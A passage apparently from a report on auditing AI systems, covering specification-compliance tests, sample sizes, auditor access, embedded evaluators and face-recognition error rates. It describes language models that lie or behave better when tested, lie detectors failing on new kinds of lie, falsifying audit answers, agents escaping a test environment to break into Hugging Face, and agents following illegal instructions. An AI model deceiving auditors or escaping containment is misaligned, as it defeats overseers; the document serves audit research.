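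The first criticism is only partly fair to AstraZeneca. The company did start from fixed principles, but it drew them up in consultation with employees, and its auditors asked open-ended questions instead of working through a checklist. The second criticism is stronger, since the auditors relied on the kind of evidence that Wu distrusts. Close observation would take a lot of time, however. AstraZeneca's audit used 2,000 hours even though nobody watched developers at their desks, and an observer who spends months with one team can't easily cover a company with 76,000 employees. An observer would also need some idea of which choices matter ethically.

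### Principles that companies withdraw and laws absorb

Another test of whether a principle is a commitment is whether a company keeps it when doing so would lose money. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

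In February 2025 Google removed the list. To explain the change, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The new version promises appropriate human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. These promises are much harder to audit than the list was, because an outsider could check whether Google was building weapons but would have to argue about whether its oversight was appropriate.

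The revision shows how easily a company can drop a voluntary commitment. If anything, the removal suggests that Google expected the list to restrict it, not that the commitment had been empty, because a company has little reason to delete a promise that doesn't limit what it can do.

Principles can also become harder to drop. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 drew on them a month later. Neither text was binding. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and the EU then used nearly the same wording in the AI Act, where it helps determine which products the law covers. AstraZeneca's staff had argued over what counts as AI without a legal definition to settle it.

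The Act also requires transparency, human oversight and accuracy from high-risk systems. These values appear in the OECD's principles and in dozens of other documents, so it is hard to say how much any one document contributed. The definition is easier to trace to the OECD because the wording matches. The change may matter a good deal to developers, because regulation was what made Vakkuri's interviewees pay attention.

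Turning a principle into law doesn't necessarily make it easier to test on an AI system. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from 11 documents and checked which ones an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response or action. An assistant could do so with 68% of the rules in AI developers' own documents, but only 32% of those in laws on AI transparency and 25% of those in financial conduct regulations. Laws mostly place duties on firms. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. This is a duty about design, even though the result is something the system says.

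### Testing models against their developers' specifications

The developers' documents in that comparison were OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both are model specifications, published descriptions of how a developer intends its models to behave. They contain ethical principles, such as honesty, and detailed rules about style and safety. A specification gives an auditor an unusually direct standard because the developer has said in advance what the model should do.

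In these tests, researchers write prompts to probe each rule, collect the model's responses, and have a second model judge whether each response complies. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested 16 models from six developers. Their main measure uses a developer's own model as the judge. They reason that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model is judging. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's published test of its own models. Rhodes and Singer, of the company Confidential Core AI, wrote four prompts for each rule, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure.

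| Test | Prompts | Judge | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2,360 | The developer's own model | Anthropic 82%, OpenAI 76%, Google 64% |
| Guo and Wolfe | 596 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-4o 72%, o3 80%, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% |
| Rhodes and Singer | 1,588 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% to 88% across models, with strict rules weighted more heavily |

These percentages don't estimate how often models break the rules in ordinary use. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts of varying difficulty to draw out both good and bad responses. Google's figure comes from rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking their absolute scores too seriously, since they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such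 cases arise.

GPT-4o's measured compliance varies widely with the test method. It complied on 72% of OpenAI's prompts, yet Rhodes and Singer report that it failed 70.7% of the strict rules that apply to it in the same document. Two Claude models failed none and 9.1% of theirs. OpenAI's prompts are simple everyday requests, while Rhodes and Singer's include adversarial ones. Counting failed rules instead of failed responses may also widen the gap. If one bad response out of four were enough to fail a rule, and failures were independent, a model that complied 72% of the time would fail about 73% of the rules (1 − 0.72⁴). Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules, nearly all from developers' documents, because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. Models usually obey such rules, so leaving them out makes compliance look worse.

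The judge is another source of error. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm requires the model to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' examples, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR would have prevented the harm. GPT-5 Thinking had the highest score in OpenAI's test and was also the judge. The rankings are more trustworthy than the scores, because when Rhodes and Singer had two other models re-judge the stored responses, the ranking stayed the same but one model's score varied by as much as 22 percentage points.

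High compliance with a specification doesn't prove that the specification caused the behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Model Spec is in many ways descriptive as well as a target, and a description will match the model whether or not it influences it. A better test is whether models follow their own developer's document more closely than other companies' models do. After adjusting for some documents being harder to satisfy than others, Rhodes and Singer could not distinguish this advantage from zero. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did.

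Ahmed and colleagues did find a difference on one distinctive rule, that refusals should normally be a single sentence and never preachy. OpenAI's models mostly followed it, and most other models did badly. Almost every developer wants its models to be honest and harmless, so models following those rules is weak evidence that the document affected them. The refusal rule provides better evidence because other developers had no particular reason to train for it. Still, OpenAI may have written down a style that its models already had.

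An experiment closer to McNamara's design tested AI agents, which can send emails and make phone calls as well as answer questions. In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the Aithos Foundation (2026) placed models in simulated businesses where carrying out an instruction would break EU law. In one scenario, an executive tells the assistant to book a dental appointment and hide the fact that it is an AI. On average, the models stayed within the law 31% of the time. When the researchers told them to obey EU law and gave them the legal text and worked examples of the breaches to avoid, average compliance rose to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

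The effect is real, although it would have been hard to detect one of that size in McNamara's experiment. As a commenter on the post pointed out, the models still had instructions to act illegally, so the experiment measures what happens when a written rule conflicts with a specific order, a conflict that developers in a company also face.

The Aithos Foundation also checked the models against their own developers' usage policies. AI judges found breaches in anywhere from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nobody corrected their verdicts by hand. Most of these policies set rules for customers and contain no commitments about the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers in the comparison with specifications for the model itself, had the lowest breach rates. Perhaps writing a specification helps, or perhaps companies that work harder on model behaviour are also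 more likely to write one.

A specification can itself be faulty, so a low compliance score may reflect a badly written rule. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) had a language model search OpenAI's Model Spec for conflicting rules, and confirmed five cases by hand. One rule requires the model to leave alone any part of a text the user hasn't asked to change. Another requires that code should normally run without syntax errors. If a user submits faulty code and asks for only comments to be added and only code in the reply, the model has to break one of the two rules. OpenAI's staff responded positively and began discussing the cases internally. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used over 300,000 queries that set principles against each other, and found thousands of cases of contradiction or ambiguity.

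Chan warns that publishing scores could make the rules worse, because a developer under pressure to show high compliance might write vaguer rules or leave out those its models are likely to fail. Regulators could limit this by asking for evidence themselves, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly does this. It requires developers to send their specifications to the EU's AI Office, but according to Chan the duty to document compliance probably covers only behaviour linked to systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation.

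## How many queries and how much access an auditor needs

The tests of model specifications used between 596 and 2,360 prompts each. Whether that is enough depends on how small a difference the testers want to detect and whether the system gives them the same answers as everyone else.

### Sample size

Suppose a system has a true error rate p, and an auditor tests it on n cases picked at random from those it meets in use. Score each case 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The observed error rate is the average of n scores, so if the cases are independent, its variance is p(1 − p)/n. An average of many scores falls within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value about 95% of the time, which gives the margin of error:

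E = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E²

To measure an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, an auditor needs 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.01², or about 750 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 3,000. Rates near 50% require the most cases, about 9,600 for a margin of one point. OpenAI tested its own models on 596 prompts, so a score of 89% has a margin of about 2.5 points. GPT-5 Thinking's two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could therefore be due to which prompts the testers wrote.

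The formula breaks down when the auditor finds no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Statisticians use the "rule of three" instead. A system with error rate p gets through n independent tests without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At 95% confidence, then, 300 tests without an error rule out only error rates above about 1%. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could pass all 300 and still get nearly 10,000 answers a day wrong. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests without an error.

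An auditor who samples at random needs many more cases to measure error rates in small subgroups. If a group makes up 5% of a system's users, a random sample of 750 contains about 38 of its members. If the error rate for that group is 2%, the auditor will see no errors in it almost half the time. To reach 750 members of the group, the auditor would have to sample 15,000 users, or 75,000 for a group that makes up 1%. An auditor who knows which group each person belongs to can sample 750 from each group directly, but company records often lack that information.

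Comparing two groups takes still more queries for the same precision, because both rates are uncertain and their variances add. Suppose an auditor runs 200 men and 200 women through a hiring tool that selects about half of each. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their selection rates is 1.96 × √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or about ten percentage points. An audit of that size can find a large disparity but will often miss a small one.

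These formulas account only for sampling error. They assume that the answer key is right and that cases are chosen at random, but testers often write prompts to provoke failures. Ten near-copies of one prompt provide less evidence than ten different prompts, so counting them all separately can make a test look more precise than it is.

### The debate over black-box access

Auditors have disagreed for years about whether queries are enough, and Casper and colleagues argue that they are not. An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more effectively, study how the model arrives at its answers, and train it further to check for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Companies resist giving this access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Even black-box access carries some risk, since outsiders have used queries alone to extract training data from models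 and copy their abilities.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe a range of positions between these two. Some researchers treat black-box access as a necessary minimum, and others hold that the right level depends on the question. The evidence they review is mixed. In one "auditing game", researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and a team that could only send queries failed. But in another comparison, deception detectors with white-box access were only slightly better than those without it.

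The game involved few teams, and it gave the successful one several kinds of access at once, so it can't show which kind mattered. It also doesn't show whether the losing team could have succeeded with more queries.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested this by simulating audits. Their auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained on labelled examples to carry out an audit task. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it had, and its size, which stood for the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation), starting with the one nearest the output and working back. The researchers ran every combination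 64 times with different random settings.

They chose three tasks:

- **Estimating a fairness gap.** The gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and rewarded or penalised the gap during training so that its size varied. The probe saw 4 to 100 queries with the model's responses, and had to estimate the gap for models it had not met before.
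- **Detecting falsified answers.** A dishonest developer reports an answer that its model really gave, but to a different input. The probe had to decide whether each reported answer was genuine. The models were 1,500 more small classifiers.
- **Detecting lies.** The audited systems were four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each had judged whether statements were true or false, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a statement that it otherwise gets right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

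For the fairness gap, the researchers measured the average error of the estimate, so an error of 0.05 means the probe was off by five percentage points on average. For the other two tasks they used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a detector gives every answer a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

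| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (error) | Cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe was fairly large | Cut it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Falsified answers (AUROC) | Raised it from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 per model | Rarely helped |
| Lies (AUROC) | First hidden layer added 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 |

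The fairness result is what sampling statistics would suggest. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to measure it, and the main limit is how many of them the auditor sees. The benefit of a larger probe is less relevant to real audits, because an auditor can subtract one average from the other with almost no computing power, whereas the probe had to learn to estimate the gap from examples.

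For falsified answers, a probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" that belongs to someone else's application looks the same as a genuine one, so the probe would have had to learn the audited model itself to detect the mismatch. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. They also think a developer would find it harder to fake many layers convincingly than to change one answer.

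In detecting lies, more queries could partly make up for less access, and vice versa. The probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with that layer and 3,000 transcripts. An auditor seeking internal access to a company's model would therefore gain most from asking for that one layer. But a rule about access that suits one model could be wrong for another. From the text of the reply alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral it kept improving with deeper layers.

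Even when a detector scores 0.98, most of its flags can be wrong if lies are rare. Such a detector might catch 90% of lies and flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 100 is a lie, then out of 10,000 replies it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so about 15% of its flags would be right.

The probes also did poorly on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new ones. The new kinds included a model that denied knowing an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, and one that argued for the opposite of how it normally describes itself. Where a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47). More training data generally made performance on new lies slightly worse, and so did more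 access for some kinds of lie. A plausible explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognise a model under orders to deceive, which is of little use when nobody has given such an order. This is the most worrying result for an auditor, because a lie detector could look almost perfect in validation and then miss the lies that matter, and the auditor would have no labelled examples to reveal the problem.

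These audits were simulated, which limits how far the results apply to real ones. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. The probes learned from labelled examples, and a real auditor seldom has a thousand similar models whose fairness gaps are already known. The paper's charts also plot the run that scored best on the test data out of 64 at each setting, so they show what a probe could do in favourable conditions. On the other hand, a better method might do more with the same resources. The experiments tested access only as far as hidden layers. They did not test access to weights, training data or documents, or let the auditor choose each query based on the result of the last. The auditing game suggests that some of those matter, so the finding that access has diminishing returns doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. It does show that there is no single answer to how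 much access an auditor needs, and that a law that specifies access but not queries leaves out part of what an auditor needs.

### Auditees that answer auditors differently

A black-box audit measures only the answers the auditor receives, so if the auditee recognises the auditor's queries and answers them differently, the results don't show what users get. More queries don't help, because they reduce the sampling error but not this bias. Volkswagen's software similarly recognised emissions tests and lowered the cars' emissions during them.

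*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from Japan, where regulators were searching Meta's public advertisement library for scams. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the regulators' search terms, run the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up, which made the library look cleaner than the platform was.

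Goyal and colleagues note that language models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves better under test misleads the auditor whether or not the developer intended it.

Hiding a disparity can take very few false answers. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, each answer moves its group's selection rate by half a percentage point. If the law allows a gap between the two rates up to some threshold, a company whose tool is one point over it could pass by changing two of the 400 answers. A company ten points over would have to change 20. Godinot and colleagues prove that, in general, the minimum number of changes equals the excess gap times the size of the smaller group, rounded up. An audit that includes few members of a minority is therefore easier to falsify as well as less precise.

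One defence is to include verification queries, whose correct answers the auditor has already obtained some other way, such as by using the product as a customer. The auditor catches the company if it falsifies any of them. Suppose that the company changes m of n answers, that the auditor has k verification queries, and that each has a probability q of going unrecognised. The chance of catching the company is

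1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

With 20 verification queries that the company can't recognise, an auditor has a 64% chance of catching at least one changed answer if the company changed 20 of 400, but only about a 10% chance if it changed two. If the company recognises half of the verification queries, the 64% chance drops to about 40%. An audit of 400 people has a margin of error of about ten points, so a one-point excess is hard to establish anyway.

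Other defences rest on different assumptions:

- Auditors can compare the answers with what they already know about the correct ones. This works only if the company doesn't know exactly what they know.
- Cryptographic proofs can show that a model has a certain property without revealing the model. The company has to take part in producing the proof, and the computation can be expensive.
- Secure hardware can vouch for which program produced an answer, provided that everyone trusts the manufacturer.

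Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit cases in a larger set. The company labels the whole set, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to read the labels for a chosen subset without the company learning which cases are in it. Because the company can't target that subset, it has to falsify many more labels to be confident of passing, which gives the auditor more chances to catch it. The scheme doesn't require changing the model, but it does require a regulator that can force the company to label the extra cases, and verification queries that the company can't recognize.

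Uninvited auditors usually have an advantage over official ones, because a researcher who poses as an ordinary customer is harder to single out than a regulator who has announced an inspection. However, such a researcher gets only black-box access, often with a limit on queries.

### Published code and data access in the EU

Companies can also offer access by publishing their code. X, formerly Twitter, released much of the code behind its recommendation system in 2023 and a major update in 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, said in 2023 that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the system would probably show users.

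Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested that by auditing the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the code that assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it, checking that the running system could reach each piece of code. They sorted the components into four classes: those an auditor can inspect fully, those whose logic is visible but whose settings are not, those where the code only calls something outside the release, and those that appear in name only.

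They found 13 dead ends, places where live code depends on something X did not publish. The most important is the ranking model, which predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as the chance that a user will like or reply to a post. The system weights these predictions and adds them up to get the post's score. X did not release the model, and all 30 published weights default to zero because X sets the real ones elsewhere. An auditor can therefore see that the system predicts replies, but not whether a predicted reply raises a post's score.

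Labels from Grok, X's language model, cause a similar problem. The code shows exactly how its filters can use these labels to remove posts marked as spam, violent or adult, but it doesn't show how Grok labels a post as spam. Publishing Grok's weights and prompts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run.

The audit still established that in 2023 the code multiplied the scores of blue-checkmark subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. That boost no longer runs in the 2025 version, but the checkmark is still an input to the unpublished ranking model. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They also found 36 references to missing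 settings in old code that the current system never reaches. Without the reachability check, they would have reported those as further dead ends.

X gave auditors some outside-the-box access by publishing source code, but no white-box access. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. In January 2026 X published a rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. They recommend combining code with black-box audits. Earlier audits of outputs found, for example, that new accounts saw a right-leaning timeline during the 2024 US election. Code can help auditors find where in the system such a skew arises.

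X chose what to publish, but EU law gives some researchers a claim to information that a company would rather keep private. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act grants vetted researchers access to non-public data from online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, where they need it to assess systemic risks such as threats to elections or children. The Act doesn't mention source code in this context, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that Article 40(4) doesn't exclude it. They list information missing from their own analysis that researchers could request, including the real weights and the instructions given to Grok.

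A legal right to data doesn't guarantee usable data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. Godinot and colleagues list earlier problems with other arrangements: platforms delayed promised data, supplied data with errors that undermined published studies, and in one case changed an algorithm without notice while researchers were studying it. The right also covers only very large platforms, so it doesn't help someone who wants to audit a hiring tool.

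### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Before 2026, most evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo adds that these risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

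Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the incident, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

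Evaluators had worked under restrictive terms before. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about it. METR had more freedom in a pilot earlier that year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't judge whether the missing material matters.

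In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions.

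OpenAI had set out its own principles for assessors in September. They include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce disclosed terms that are more restrictive than METR's terms at Anthropic.

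| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
| Who publishes | METR | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce |
| What the company can redact | Narrow redactions | It may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | It may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
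| Further limits | No company veto | Staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish the point independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the pilot and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce, whereas Meta paid its compliance reviewer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo has a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

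OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

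Embedded evaluators see far more than any outside auditor, but the company decides who comes in and what they look at. The right to explain a refusal reduces this problem, because a company that withholds evidence at least has to let readers know. It helps less with models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo considers internal use one of the riskiest stages, and Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If Transluce finds a serious problem in such a model, it can report the problem in full to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but can't publish the result.

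## Accuracy tests on data with known answers

An evaluator inside an AI company can see records that outsiders can't, but someone running an accuracy test usually needs only the product and a set of questions with known answers. Most of the work goes into those answers. A tester goes through six steps, and each can go wrong:

1. Fix the task. The tester decides what goes into the system and what counts as a correct output. A common mistake is to test a narrower task than the one people use the system for, such as testing software without the person who operates it.
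2. Build a test set that represents each group the system will meet. If most cases come from one group, the average mainly measures accuracy for that group.
3. Establish the ground truth. Someone has to label every case, and the labels can be wrong or depend on categories that people dispute.
4. Set the threshold. Many systems output a score, and somebody chooses how high it must be to count as a match. Error rates at one threshold don't carry over to another.
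5. Count errors separately for each group and each kind of error. A single combined figure can hide a group for which the system works badly.
6. Report the uncertainty, which is largest for groups that make up a small part of the test set.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photograph of a face as male or female. Face recognition is a different task, identifying a particular person, so the results don't directly measure how often police software picks the wrong suspect.

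Existing test sets were a poor basis for comparing groups. In one released by the US government, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their many women in parliament and to include skin types near both ends of the range. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

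A dermatologist gave the final skin type labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", partly because a judgment from a photograph can easily be one point off. They labeled gender based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, so the "correct" answer was the gender that other people perceived. The companies didn't clarify in their documentation whether their products classified biological sex or gender identity.

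The researchers couldn't choose the threshold. Each company had set its own, and only IBM's product gave a confidence score along with the label. These were the error rates:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
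| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The famous comparison of 34.7% with 0.8% combines error rates from two different products. The first is IBM's rate for darker-skinned women, and the second is Face++'s rate for lighter-skinned men, the highest of any product for that group. IBM's own gap was slightly larger, 34.7% against 0.3%. The products' overall accuracy, between 88% and 94%, does not show these differences. A breakdown by skin type alone would not show that Face++ made fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group.

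The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but they appear to be the share of each group's faces that a product got wrong. Averaging IBM's four rates, weighted by group size, gives 12.1%, its rate for everyone. The mistaken definition doesn't affect the finding, but it matters when comparing the figures with other tests.

The set contained about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives IBM's 34.7% a margin of error of about six points, so chance can't explain the gap. Photo quality was a more serious worry, because the European parliaments tended to publish sharper pictures with less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately analyzed the 437 South African members, whose photographs were consistent and covered a wide range of skin types. Error rates in this group were 23.8% to 36.0% for darker-skinned women and 0% to 1.6% for lighter-skinned men,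 which is good evidence that photo quality wasn't the main cause. The evidence is weaker for smaller groups, such as the lighter-skinned South African women. None of the products made an error on them, but there were only about 27, so by the rule of three the true error rate could be as high as 11%.

The test also can't show why the products failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. The results date from 2017, and a re-audit the following year found much lower error rates for darker-skinned women.

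### Face recognition tests at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests two kinds of face recognition. One-to-one algorithms compare two photographs, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. One-to-many algorithms search for a face in a database of photographs, called a gallery. In both, a false positive is a wrong match and a false negative is a missed match.

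To study demographic differences, NIST (2019) used 18.27 million images, of 8.49 million people, from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other images, NIST had only the country of birth, so it kept to 24 countries with less long-distance immigration. Country of birth is a rough substitute for race, and it would have worked badly for people born in the United States.

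People have drawn opposite lessons from the results. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, reports that most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white men. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that error rates for one-to-one algorithms were generally below 1%, and that one-to-many algorithms from six suppliers had no detectable differences in false positives. Both accounts can be true because the first gives ratios for most algorithms, while the second gives absolute rates and picks out the best algorithms.

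More recent results still show large differences between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a one-to-one algorithm from Innovatrics, set at a threshold meant to produce about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 when both photographs showed Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

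For one-to-many searches, NIST uses a gallery of about 350,000 people. It sets each threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery produce a false match. One algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. Part of this gap arises because the gallery contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances for a false match. The rest, a factor of 60 or more, comes from the algorithm. Another algorithm on the same leaderboard kept every group's rate within three times the rate for Eastern European women, which shows that such gaps are avoidable.

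A low rate for a single comparison is less reassuring when the system makes many of them. If an algorithm compares a face with N others and each comparison has a false match rate f, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

which is close to N × f when that product is small. NIST works through a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between the sexes. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then produces a false match about 20% of the time (20,000 × 0.00001), and a search for a man 0.8% of the time. After 1,000 searches for each, about 200 women and 8 men have a false match, although women are the minority in the gallery. The formula doesn't fit every product, since some search the gallery without comparing each pair.

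### Moving the threshold

Suppose a program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. Pairs that show the same person score 80 on average. Pairs that show different people average 40 in group A and 45 in group B, perhaps because the training data contained fewer people from group B. If all the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the error rates are:

| Threshold | False positives, group A | False positives, group B | False negatives, both groups |
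|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.62% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 70 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 16% |
| 75 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 31% |

Raising the threshold from 65 to 70 gives group B the false positive rate that group A had before, but more than doubles the missed matches for everyone. It also widens the relative gap between the groups from 3.7 to 4.6 times, while narrowing the absolute gap. A claim that a product makes "five times as many false matches" for one group therefore means little without the threshold.

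NIST suggests setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, because an operator's system usually can't change its threshold for each person. This protects that group from false matches but causes more misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is harmed by each kind of error. A false positive might let a stowaway onto a plane at a boarding gate or get an innocent visitor thrown out of a sports arena.

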